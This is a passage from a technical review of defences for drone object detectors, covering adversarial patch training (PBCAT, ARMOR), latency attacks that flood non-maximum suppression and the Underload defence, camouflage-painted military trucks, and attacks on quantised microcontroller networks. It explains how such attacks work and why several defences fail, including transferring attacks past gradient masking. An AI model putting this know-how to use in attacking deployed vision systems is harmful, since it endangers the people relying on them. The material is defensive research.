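The faint noise was essential. Li and colleagues tested their detectors on people holding adversarial patches and scored them by AP, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the person enough. A detector trained on patches alone reached 0.354, slightly worse than the 0.373 of a detector with no defence. Adding the noise raised AP to 0.728, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 0.776. In a separate comparison, doubling the patch's width lowered AP from 0.783 to 0.634, possibly because a big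 patch destroys too much of the object for the network to learn from.

PBCAT also helped against clothes covered entirely in an adversarial texture, a type of attack not used in training. AP on one such texture rose from 0.002 to 0.602. Clean AP on the photographs used for the patch test fell only from 0.962 to 0.954. All these attacks were defence-aware. Ten rival defences without adversarial training, mostly filters on the image or the network's internal signals, reached an AP of at most 0.644 against the patch and 0.060 against that texture.

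These results for detecting people are impressive, but they don't carry over easily to a drone. Li and colleagues trained on 118,287 labelled images, which took 44 hours on eight graphics cards for their main detector, compared with 34 hours for an earlier adversarial method without patches. They also started from a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the pixels, that had already been adversarially trained on a very large image collection. No such backbone was available for the YOLO detectors, so *PBCAT* contains no YOLO results, although Li and colleagues expect the method to work there too. An operator with a YOLO detector and several hundred pictures of a car park needs a different method.

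### ARMOR's three phases

ARMOR (Adversarial Robustness with Manifold-Oriented Training) is for this operator. Wang and colleagues point out that aerial footage is plentiful but labels are scarce. Every site has its own camera angle, height and light, and somebody has to draw the boxes around the cars by hand. ARMOR needs no labels beyond those boxes, which ordinary training also requires.

ARMOR is based on the assumption that realistic images occupy only a small, structured part of the space of all possible images. This part is called the data manifold, and a network that relies only on its features should be harder to fool. Existing methods approximate the manifold with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, and then apply adversarial training. Training the generative model takes around 10,000 images, even if it starts from a model already trained on other pictures.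 Wang and colleagues replace the generative model with a much cruder operation, painting everything outside the bounding boxes black.

They also replace the optimised patch with a random one. If $B$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, $m$ marks a patch area in the middle of each box, and $r$ is a pattern of random pixels, a training image becomes

$$x_{train} = (1-m)\odot(B\odot x) + m\odot r$$

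The program draws new patterns in every round of training. It doesn't search for the worst case, so there is no inner maximum to compute and each weight update takes about as much computation as in ordinary training. The detector learns to recognise a car even with a square of coloured noise on its roof. Wang and colleagues liken the blacking-out to a mathematical projection, because doing it twice gives the same result as doing it once. The comparison is loose, since an image of a car surrounded by black is not very realistic.

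Training begins with ordinary *fine-tuning*, in which a detector that already recognises cars in other aerial pictures continues training on full images from the new site. This adapts it to the camera and gives the later phases a good starting point. In the second phase the detector trains only on the blacked-out images, so it can't use the background to find cars.

In a blacked-out image, everything that isn't black belongs to a car's box, so the network can learn to report a car wherever there is any texture. On a real street, this would cause false alarms everywhere. The third phase therefore mixes the full images back in, like those the detector receives in flight, to teach it that most of the visible world contains no cars.

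### What each phase repairs

Wang and colleagues tested this on 843 images from Du and colleagues, taken by a fixed camera pointing down at a side street. They trained YOLOv3 on the first 780 and kept the last 63 for testing. They enlarged the training set by adding ten copies of each image with random changes such as fog, snow or brighter light.

Each attack put the same patch on every car's roof, optimised to be smooth and printable. For the transfer attack, Wang and colleagues optimised the patch against the detector as it was before any training on this street. For the defence-aware attack on ARMOR, they optimised it against ARMOR's finished network. Their main measure is the average confidence over all cars in the test images.

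To find out which ingredient does what, they added them one at a time:

| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, transfer attack | Confidence, defence-aware attack | AP, clean | AP, defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| + weather changes | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| + random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
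| + blacked-out phase | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| + mixed phase (full ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ARMOR without the blacked-out phase | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Random patches help without lowering clean confidence, but confidence under the defence-aware attack is still only 0.25. The blacked-out images raise it to 0.59. As expected, they also reduce clean performance: AP falls to 0.64, and Wang and colleagues found many false alarms among the predictions. The mixed phase repairs this almost completely and keeps the gain in robustness.

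In the last row, the operator skips the blacked-out phase and goes straight to the mixed one, and the detector does slightly better on clean images and against the transfer attack. Those differences, 0.02 and 0.05, are too small to rely on with 63 test images, but the 0.13 difference under the defence-aware attack is harder to dismiss.

### Comparison with other defences

Wang and colleagues compared ARMOR with plain fine-tuning, which included the weather changes, and with three defences that process images in flight. PAD looks for suspicious regions and covers them. SHIELD compresses the image to remove fine detail. Randomised smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and combines the answers. This can take thousands of runs per frame, which is too many for a small drone.

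| Defence | Clean | Transfer attack | "Defence-aware" attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| SHIELD | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| PAD | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Only ARMOR keeps average confidence above the usual threshold of 0.50 under attack. A patch of random pixels, a control missing from Du and colleagues' flights, lowered ARMOR's confidence by just 0.05. SHIELD and PAD probably struggled because the attack patches are smooth. SHIELD's compression removes fine detail, but these patches contain little of it, and in one example PAD covered only one of two patches. Shrestha and colleagues similarly warned that filters may miss patterns made to survive printing.

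The table uses quotation marks because the three in-flight defences were not tested against attacks built for them. Wang and colleagues reused the patch optimised against the fine-tuned detector that runs behind each defence. A patch optimised to pass through PAD as well might have lowered PAD's score further, so reusing the patch probably favours ARMOR's rivals. The figures therefore don't measure how well those defences resist an attacker who knows about them.

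Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training by fine-tuning on the same few images and found it highly unstable, with bad results throughout, but they left out the numbers. This is a more awkward omission, because the case for random patches over optimised ones rests on that comparison.

Average precision (AP) also makes ARMOR's advantage look smaller. Under the defence-aware patch, plain fine-tuning with weather changes scored 0.95 and ARMOR 0.97. AP doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is high whenever real cars score above false boxes, even if all the scores are low. The operator of this camera might therefore recover many hidden cars by lowering the threshold. Wang and colleagues did not try that, and it could easily fail over unfamiliar ground, where more objects resemble cars and false boxes score higher.

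### A moving drone, a smaller network and printed patches

The side street is an easy place to do well in one respect. The test images come from the same video feed as the training images, so the detector already knows the street. Wang and colleagues went on to vary the setting, the network and the attack:

| Test | Patch | No defence | Fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over a car park | None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
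| | Transfer | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| | Defence-aware | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv11n | None | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | Transfer, from YOLOv3 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Side street | Printed, transfer | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars | None | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| | Printed, transfer | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The 541 drone images are the most relevant to this report. The camera moves, so the background keeps changing. ARMOR withstood the defence-aware patch better on these images than on the street ones, perhaps because a detector that ignores the background is less affected when it changes. But the drone images all show the same car park, and ARMOR would need a harder test for a drone that flies over a different one each day.

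YOLOv11n is small enough for small drones, with 3 million weights that take up 5 MB, compared with over 60 million weights and 241 MB for YOLOv3. ARMOR kept YOLOv11n's confidence at 0.68, but the attack was weak. The patch was built on YOLOv3, and even the fine-tuned detector stayed above the threshold. Nobody has yet shown how YOLOv11n performs against a patch built on its own weights. There is some reason for doubt, because Canady and colleagues found that adversarial training helped a small YOLO much less than a large one.

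For the printed test, Wang and colleagues stuck a transfer patch on the roof of a real car. ARMOR's confidence was 0.75, close to the 0.73 of the digital test. They give no result for a printed random patch, and the clean scores they list for comparison seem to come from the 63 digital test images, since the values match exactly. It is therefore unclear how much of the other two detectors' drop in confidence came from the adversarial pattern and how much from a sheet of paper in different light. The large gap between the detectors under the same patch is still good evidence that ARMOR helps.

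### Blur and a stronger attack

ARMOR's clearest weakness is motion blur. Wang and colleagues tested this with three palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous. Without any patch, ARMOR's confidence fell to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for plain fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that ARMOR relies so heavily on the car's appearance that it performs worse when the car looks different. They did not test the same models standing still, so the use of toys may also have contributed to the drop.

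For a drone, blur is a more common problem than an attacker. On the toy cars ARMOR loses 0.30 of confidence when there is no patch and gains 0.36 when there is one. If a share $q$ of the cars carries a patch, ARMOR has the higher average only when

$$0.36\,q > 0.30\,(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ has to exceed about 45 per cent. An operator may of course care far more about one hidden car than about several ordinary ones, and sharp images change the sum entirely. But a defence that costs this much on blurred images needs blurred images in its training set before anyone relies on it in flight.

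Average confidence also doesn't show how many cars the detector misses. Under the defence-aware attack on the street, ARMOR's confidence averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 27 per cent of the cars would score below 0.50 and be dropped from the output. The same estimate for the transfer attack is 7 or 8 per cent. These figures are rough because real scores can't exceed 1, but an attack success ratio would have been more useful to an operator than the average.

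Wang and colleagues also tried to break their own defence. They altered the defence-aware attack in five ways, which gave average confidences between 0.48 and 0.66. Four of the five changes lowered ARMOR's confidence, by 0.05 to 0.14. The strongest version started from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch and pushed the average just under the usual threshold. They seem to have made each change separately, starting from the original attack. A determined attacker would combine the changes, and the result could well be lower than 0.48.

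Their explanation of why the method works is less convincing than the results. They measured how many independent directions the network's internal features vary in, expecting fewer after ARMOR, and found 1.64 against 1.74 for the undefended detector, with standard deviations above 0.5. They also compared ARMOR with a detector that had never been trained on images of this street, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for the difference.

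ARMOR adds no step during flight, but Wang and colleagues report no timings on a drone's computer. Canady and colleagues saw a slight slowdown after retraining, so a quick measurement on the actual board is advisable. ARMOR also has no specific defense against attacks meant to slow the detector down. Another training method, Underload, is designed to counter those attacks.

### Retraining after deployment: striped trucks

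All of this training happens before take-off, but an opponent can change the scene afterwards. Pictures that appeared in June 2026 show Russian military trucks in Ukraine painted with bold black-and-white stripes. Two specialists told the broadcaster RFE/RL that they thought the paint could confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones.

Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explained that a detector learns to link colours, patterns and textures with labels, so it would work less well on patterns missing from its training images. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin described the painted trucks as "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the network learned from. He expected any one design to work only briefly. The network would need retraining on thousands of images of painted trucks, and would need it again if the other side changed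 the paint. One truck had already appeared with swirls instead of stripes.

None of this shows that the stripes work. RFE/RL published no detection rates for painted and unpainted trucks, and the specialists were reasoning from how such networks learn in general. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed military technology initiative, told RFE/RL that its side was adapting continuously but declined to give specifics. Its spokesman said that a human authorises every strike, and people recognise a striped truck easily. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, cited in Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry?* (2026), added that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the paint. If the stripes have an effect, it is probably during the search for targets. UAS Vision's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint to Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* notes that they could also backfire, because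 a drone could learn to look for the stripes, which nothing else on the battlefield resembles.

There is no sign that anyone optimised the stripes against a particular network, so they may not be adversarial examples in the strict sense, but the remedy for the detector's owner is much the same. It is hard to predict whether ARMOR would help. Its random patches cover only part of a vehicle, whereas paint changes the whole surface, and the blur test suggests that ARMOR may perform worse when the vehicle itself looks unfamiliar. PBCAT's success with unfamiliar clothing is more encouraging, but it required a large image collection and a specially prepared backbone.

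Collecting and labeling images will probably delay an update more than computing time, since training on ARMOR's 780 images is a small job for a graphics card. Somebody has to obtain pictures of the new paint from several heights and angles, when only a few painted trucks exist, and then draw the bounding boxes. At one minute per image, labeling 3,000 images takes 50 hours, which a team can share. Pasting stripes onto trucks in pictures that already have labels, as ARMOR does with random patches, would save much of this work, but the stripes might not look like real paint in real light.

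The operator also has to set aside some of the new pictures to test whether the updated detector finds striped trucks, and needs a set of older pictures to test whether it still finds the green ones.

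## Keeping the detector fast under attack: Underload

ARMOR and PBCAT train a detector to keep finding objects that an attacker wants to hide. An attacker can also do the reverse with a *latency attack*, which makes the detector report many objects that don't exist. The detector then takes so long to sort out the false boxes that its answer comes too late for the drone to use.

The weak point is the step that removes duplicate boxes, called *non-maximum suppression* (NMS). A detector usually produces many slightly different boxes for the same car. NMS keeps the box with the highest confidence, compares it with every other box and deletes those that overlap it too much. It then repeats this with the highest-confidence box that remains, until every box has been kept or deleted. The usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they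 cover.

### Why false boxes take so much time

Suppose a detector proposes 100 boxes for five cars, 20 for each. The first round takes 99 comparisons and deletes 19 duplicates. The other four rounds take 79, 59, 39 and 19 comparisons, which makes 295 in total. If the 100 boxes all lie in different places, no comparison deletes anything, and NMS has to compare every pair. For $n$ boxes that makes

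$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes. For 1,000 boxes it is 499,500 and for 10,000 about 50 million, so ten times as many boxes mean about a hundred times as much work.

An attacker therefore wants many boxes with little overlap. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) computed a single pattern of pixel changes that adds phantom boxes to many images. The detector still finds the real objects, so the attack can go unnoticed for longer. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack aimed at small computers. It notes that developers have paid little attention to how long NMS takes, because they usually test on clean images and powerful graphics cards, where it takes hardly any time.

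Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from ARMOR's, examined software in which the GPU calculates the overlaps and the CPU deletes the boxes, with a data transfer for each box (*Can't Slow Me Down*). On desktop cards, the transfers take most of the time. On weaker Jetson boards, the overlap calculation is the bottleneck because they have few GPU cores (384 on the Xavier NX and 1,024 on the Orin NX).

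A weak board also has less spare time per image because it runs the network more slowly. In a supplement to the paper, Wang and colleagues timed YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model, after converting it with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up trained networks. At 30 images per second, each image can take at most 33.3 milliseconds.

| Device | No attack | Time to spare | Overload attack | Overload attack, with Underload |
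|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 ms | 2.5 ms | 418.5 ms | 31.0 ms |
| Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 ms | 14.1 ms | 87.7 ms | 19.9 ms |
| GTX 1650 Ti (laptop) | 14.1 ms | 19.2 ms | 64.9 ms | 14.0 ms |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super (desktop) | 6.3 ms | 27.0 ms | 28.6 ms | 6.3 ms |

Only the desktop card met the deadline under attack without a defence.

The choice of detector matters at least as much as the board. The same attack, designed with older detectors in mind, slowed the newer YOLOv8s by just 3.5 milliseconds on either Jetson. YOLOv8 proposes at most about 8,000 boxes per image and YOLOv5 about 25,000, so YOLOv8's maximum number of comparisons is roughly a tenth of YOLOv5's. But the added delay on the Xavier NX was more than a hundred times smaller than YOLOv5's, so the attack presumably also produced far fewer than 8,000 boxes.

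### Matching the number of boxes to the board

Underload is the defence that Wang and colleagues propose. It is a form of adversarial training that teaches the detector not to produce phantom boxes in the first place, and it aims for a number of boxes that a particular computer can process in time. If $n$ boxes enter NMS, the condition is

$$\alpha\frac{n^2}{S} + \beta\frac{n}{B} < T - T_{net}$$

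where $S$ is the speed at which the GPU calculates overlaps, $B$ the speed of data transfer, $T$ the time allowed per image and $T_{net}$ the time the network needs before NMS starts. The developer measures these values on the board, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are scaling factors. Solving for $n$ gives the largest permissible number of boxes:

$$n_{max} = \frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{B^2} + \frac{4\alpha\,(T-T_{net})}{S}} - \frac{\beta}{B}\right)$$

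Wang and colleagues print a different solution, with a minus sign under the root. That can't be right, because more spare time would then allow fewer boxes.

On a Jetson, where the first term dominates, the limit is roughly proportional to the square root of the spare time. The Xavier NX has 2.5 milliseconds to spare and the Orin NX has 14.1, so even if their GPUs were equally fast, the Xavier could handle only about 42 per cent as many boxes as the Orin.

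### What the detector trains against

Adversarial training needs a loss for the simulated attacker to maximise. Each latency attack has its own, and a detector trained against one might remain open to the others. Wang and colleagues instead use the objectness loss, which is already part of YOLOv5's ordinary training and measures the detector's error in judging whether a box contains an object. For a box with confidence $C$, the loss is $-\ln C$ if it contains an object and $-\ln(1-C)$ if it is empty. An empty box with a confidence of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the loss, and one with a confidence of 0.90 adds 2.30. Raising this loss therefore tends to create confident empty boxes, as a latency attack does.

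The two aims differ in that maximising the objectness loss also lowers the scores of real objects, which *Phantom Sponges* tries to avoid. To test how closely Overload's loss matches the objectness loss, Wang and colleagues altered images once with each, then compared the network's outputs by cosine similarity, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity was between 0.875 and 0.95 for most images, compared with 0 to 0.2 for the classification loss.

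They also found that phantom boxes appear in the background first, because turning empty road into a "car" takes smaller pixel changes than creating a second object on top of a real one. Underload therefore masks the real objects and adds its training noise mainly to the background, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. Because the objects stay largely undisturbed, the detector should lose less of its performance on clean images.

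The mask size is adjusted to suit the hardware. The program starts with masks as large as the objects' boxes, trains the detector and counts the boxes that an attack still produces. If there are more than $n_{max}$, it shrinks the masks so that the noise reaches more of the image, then trains again from the original weights. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure this way, but their printed pseudocode repeats the loop while the count is *below* the limit, so anyone rebuilding the method should consult their published code.

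In a test with masks of different sizes, performance on clean images kept rising as the masks grew, while accuracy under attack peaked when they were about 90 per cent as large as the objects. Wang and colleagues suspect that phantom boxes hardly fit into a very small mask, so making it somewhat larger barely reduces protection. Fitting a detector to its computer is sensible, but the paper gives no value of $n_{max}$ for any board and doesn't compare detectors trained for different boards, so its experiments don't show how much this helps.

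### Speed regained and accuracy lost

Wang and colleagues trained three detectors (YOLOv3t, YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s) on a workstation with eight graphics cards. They used two sets of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO, and road scenes from Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD). The attacks were *Phantom Sponges*, *Overload* and the older Daedalus. They ran timing tests on two Jetson boards, a desktop card and an A100 server card.

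On the Orin NX, Underload raised throughput under attack from 13 to 43 FPS. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 0.77 metres per image at 13 FPS and 0.23 metres at 43 FPS. The three retrained detectors took 13, 17 and 23 milliseconds per image. Underload adds no step in flight, and in the supplement's timings the retrained detectors ran about as fast on clean images as the ordinary ones.

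For accuracy, the comparison was with two earlier forms of adversarial training. MTD draws on the detector's separate losses for class and position, and OOD uses the objectness loss as Underload does, but without attention to the background. These are the mAP values for YOLOv5s on PASCAL VOC:

| Attack | No defence | MTD | OOD | Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.733 | 0.577 | 0.559 | 0.689 |
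| Daedalus | 0.128 | 0.501 | 0.484 | 0.503 |
| Phantom Sponges | 0.075 | 0.547 | 0.533 | 0.613 |
| Overload | 0.045 | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.533 |

OOD and Underload differ by 0.13 on clean images, which suggests that sparing the objects works. Underload performs about as well as MTD against Daedalus. On the road scenes, its lead over the better of the other two methods shrinks to between 0.004 and 0.007 for this detector.

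Wang and colleagues emphasise that YOLOv5s loses only 0.044 on clean images. That is the smallest loss among their nine combinations of detector and dataset:

| Detector | PASCAL VOC | COCO | BDD (road scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3t | 0.558 → 0.485 | 0.365 → 0.258 | 0.304 → 0.183 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.733 → 0.689 | 0.513 → 0.436 | 0.507 → 0.346 |
| YOLOv8s | 0.825 → 0.726 | 0.577 → 0.457 | 0.534 → 0.393 |

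On road scenes the detectors lose between a quarter and two fifths of their original score. Drone operators can probably expect a loss closer to this than to 0.044, because aerial images also show small vehicles against a lot of background. Underload would improve YOLOv5s's mAP on road scenes only if the Overload attack affected more than about 42 per cent of the images. For most operators, the reason to use Underload is therefore speed.

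It also depends on how strong an attack they expect. The supplement measures strength by the $l_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, and the main results use a norm of 70. At a norm of 20, the ordinary YOLOv5s scored between 0.661 and 0.709, higher than Underload under two of the three attacks. If the images had 640 by 640 pixels and brightness values from 0 to 1, as is common with YOLO, a norm of 70 corresponds to a typical change of about 16 out of 255 levels, and a norm of 20 to about 5. In that case, an attack would have to be fairly visible to do serious damage.

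### Digital attacks and realistic settings

All the attacks in the Underload tests altered digital images, and none used a printed object. An attacker would need access to the drone's images, for instance through a manipulated camera driver.

Physical versions of these attacks exist. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Daedalus also worked with printed posters, although there it was used to create false detections. Another attack in the survey, SlowPerception, projects patterns into the scene in front of self-driving cars and caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds. Slowing a drone's detector this way looks harder. A sheet of paper on a roof can hide one car, but flooding the detector with boxes requires patterns over much of the image, and a projector would have to compete with daylight.

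Wang and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat Underload. Defence-aware attacks have beaten simpler defences. Gu and colleagues describe a test in which the attacker tried to make a small computer pass too many images to a larger one, and defeated all twelve image-processing steps meant to prevent this, including JPEG compression. Underload's training noise largely spares the real objects, so a defence-aware attacker could try to crowd phantom boxes onto them and around their edges. In the mask test, the number of boxes under attack did rise with the area the masks covered.

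*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) re-tested four attacks, including the three that Wang and colleagues used, and concluded that they have very limited effects in realistic settings. The survey found that the attacks did not carry over to other YOLO versions or model sizes, so the attacker has to know exactly which detector the drone runs. Ordinary JPEG compression brought the number of boxes YOLOv8n reported back to normal for three of the four attacks.

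The re-test's conclusion about speed applies less well to drones. The re-test timed NMS with artificial numbers of boxes and compared the results with limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds, which the attacks could not reach when NMS ran on a GPU. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 1 to 5 metres in that time. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the Orin NX needed 87.7 milliseconds per image, which is within the 100-millisecond limit but far too slow for 30 images per second. The re-test also found that attacks on YOLOv5 could reach a delay of 2 seconds if NMS runs on a CPU.

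### Caps, thresholds and time limits

An operator who doesn't want to retrain the detector can limit the number of boxes, but the limit has to apply before NMS. Ultralytics's software for YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 has such a cap, but it never takes effect because it is set at 30,000, more boxes than either detector proposes. Lowering it to 1,000 would reduce the worst case for YOLOv5 from 312 million comparisons to 499,500.

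The software keeps the boxes with the highest confidence, so a real car is dropped if enough phantom boxes score higher to fill the cap. A low cap can also drop real objects without an attack, because duplicate boxes count towards it. Sixty cars with 20 boxes each make 1,200 boxes. Wang and colleagues object to caps because a high one lets phantom boxes through and a low one rejects real objects in crowded scenes.

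The same software has a second cap, normally 300, on the number of boxes that leave NMS. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered it to 10, the number of boxes under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. But Gu and colleagues point out that NMS has already finished when this cap applies. The cap therefore protects only later steps, such as the tracker. Over a car park with 50 cars, a cap of 10 would also discard at least 40 of them.

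Raising the confidence threshold removes weak boxes before NMS, but latency attacks work by raising confidence, so many phantom boxes may pass anyway. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) did not test this defense but cites an earlier finding that a higher threshold failed to stop the SlowTrack attack and made the detector miss more real objects. The detector would miss small, distant or partly hidden objects first. A higher threshold also helps an attacker who wants to hide a car, because the patch doesn't have to lower the car's score as far.

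A time limit keeps the drone from waiting indefinitely, but it may discard every detection in an image, in which case the attacker blinds the detector instead of slowing it down. When time runs out, the Ultralytics software skips the remaining images in the batch. A drone that processes one image at a time has no remaining images to skip, so it would need a limit that can interrupt NMS itself.

### Detectors without suppression

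Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, learn to report each object once, so they don't need NMS. Wang and colleagues timed RT-DETR and its predecessor DETR on images with up to 100 copies of an object, and the running time hardly changed. But they considered such detectors far too slow for small computers. That no longer holds, at least for the largest Orin board. Gu and colleagues ran all three newer detectors together with a tracker on a Jetson AGX Orin, and even under a faint attack 99 per cent of images took no more than 6 to 19 milliseconds, not counting image preparation.

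Removing NMS moves the problem to the tracker, which has to compare each new box with each object it is already following. In the *TrackFlood* tests, a digital pattern that changed pixels by up to 8 of 255 levels did not affect the detectors' speed, but detector and tracker together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long when the tracker was ByteTrack, a common choice. Every image was still processed within the 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32 levels, YOLOv10 and ByteTrack together took 6.9 times as long and missed the deadline on 62 per cent of images.

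Capping the number of boxes passed from the detector to the tracker reduces the slowdown, but it can discard far too many detections. For RT-DETR, a cap of ten boxes per image reduced the slowdown from 8 per cent to 1 per cent but removed 58 per cent of the detections on clean images. YOLO26 outputs fewer boxes, so the same cap removed only 5 per cent of them and reduced the slowdown from 17 per cent to 10 per cent. Phantom objects can also accumulate, because the tracker keeps each one for 30 frames after it was last detected. With ten new boxes per frame, the tracker may end up following about 300 objects.

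Gu and colleagues tested neither printed patterns nor an attacker who knows about the cap. They noticed that many of their phantom boxes had labels such as "chair", "umbrella" and "dining table". A drone that only follows vehicles could delete these boxes before tracking, though an attacker could respond by producing only phantom vehicles.

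## Compressed networks on microcontrollers and very small drones

Most networks are too large for a microcontroller's memory at the 32 bits per weight used in training, so developers compress them. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, pruning removes weights that contribute little, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Each method changes the network slightly, so an attack tuned to the original may work less well on the compressed version, but that doesn't make the compressed version safe.

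### Rounding to 8 bits

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, for example from −128 to 127. To store a layer's weights this way, the software picks a step size, divides each weight by it and rounds the result. If the largest weight is 1.27, a step of 1.27 / 127 = 0.01 covers the whole range:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.01 | Stored integer | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
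| 1.270 | 127.0 | 127 | 1.27 | 0 |
| −0.634 | −63.4 | −63 | −0.63 | 0.004 |
| 0.058 | 5.8 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.003 |

The error is never more than half a step, here 0.005. With 16 bits it would be at most about 0.00002.

The software also rounds the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, which can erase an attack. Suppose it rounds to the nearest 0.05. If an attacker raises a value from 1.010 to 1.013, both numbers round to 1.00 and the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a value from 1.024 to 1.026, the rounded value rises from 1.00 to 1.05, so a change of 0.002 becomes one of 0.05. Rounding removes most small changes but magnifies a few, and large changes survive it.

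### Hidden gradients

Many attacks depend on the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. An attacker who sees only the outputs can estimate it by moving a pixel value $x$ up and down by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h}$$

An output that rises exactly as fast as the input has a true slope of 1. If that output is rounded in steps of 0.05 and $h = 0.01$, the two outputs are identical at 60 per cent of points, where the estimate is 0 and gives the attacker no direction. At the other 40 per cent they differ by a full step, and the attacker overestimates the slope as 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5.

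An attack on a compressed network can fail because the gradient that guides its search is hidden, which is usually called gradient masking. Harmful changes to the image still exist, and an attacker with a full-precision copy of the network can use it to find them, then use the altered images against the compressed version.

### Three small networks under ten attacks

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) measured both effects on three image classifiers designed for microcontrollers. One sorts tiny pictures into ten kinds of object, one decides whether a picture contains a person, and one recognises diseases of coffee plants. Costa and Pinto quantised the trained networks to 16 and 8 bits following the rules of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common software package for microcontrollers. This barely reduced accuracy on clean images. At 8 bits, the object network fell from 88.3 to 87.5 per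 cent, and the other two lost at most 0.3 percentage points.

All ten attacks were digital. Six need exact gradients, which these quantisation rules make impossible to compute, so Costa and Pinto built those attacks on the full-precision network and transferred them. The other four need only the network's answers and can also target the compressed version directly. These are some of the results for the object network, as the percentage of attacked images it still classified correctly:

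| Attack | Full precision | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, transferred | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, transferred | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Square Attack, direct | 6.1 | 16.4 | 82.3 |
| Square Attack, transferred | 6.1 | 37.4 | 29.9 |

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its images are only barely misclassified, and rounding restores the correct classification for most of them. The Carlini-Wagner changes were about three times as large in $l_2$ norm and fooled the 8-bit network almost every time.

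The last two rows show the effect of a hidden gradient. Square Attack adds random squares to the image and keeps those that increase the error. Rounding hides many of the small increases that guide this search, so attacking the 8-bit network directly barely lowered its accuracy. Images made by attacking the full-precision network lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy to 29.9 per cent. When Costa and Pinto estimated the object network's gradients with small steps, 70 per cent of the values were zero at full precision and 88 per cent at 8 bits.

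They also conclude that quantisation makes a network truly more robust, because it moves images further from the point at which the answer changes. They cite attacks that needed larger changes at lower precision. Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final answer, needed an average change of 0.19 against the full-precision object network and 1.38 against the 8-bit one. But the transferred AutoAttack images had an average change of only 0.17 and still reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8 per cent. Much smaller changes than those Boundary Attack found can therefore fool the 8-bit network, and most of the apparent gain probably comes from quantisation making them harder to find.

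Their other explanation for weak transfer has a similar problem. They report that the gradients of the full-precision and compressed networks were unaligned for two of the three classifiers, with a cosine similarity of 0. If this fully explained the weak transfer, AutoAttack should have transferred badly too.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether quantisation makes networks more robust. According to Costa and Pinto, Lin and colleagues (2019) found quantised networks more vulnerable, while Duncan and colleagues (2020) found them more robust. Costa and Pinto attribute such contradictions to different quantisation rules and target hardware. The strength of the attack may matter as much. Gorsline and colleagues (2021) proposed a critical strength at which a quantised network does no better than the original.

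AutoAttack changed each colour value in the object pictures by at most about one brightness level out of 255, and rounding to 8 bits barely weakened the attack. A printed patch is likely to be well above that strength, since a black-and-white one can change a pixel by a hundred levels or more.

### Which defences fit on the chip

Costa and Pinto then tested six defences. Four retrain the network before quantisation: defensive distillation, which smooths the outputs, and three forms of adversarial training. PGD training recomputes the attack images as the network learns, ensemble training takes them from other networks, and Sinkhorn training is a variant of PGD training with a different loss. The other two clean each image. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths neighbouring pixels, while Pixel Defend uses a second network to redraw the image.

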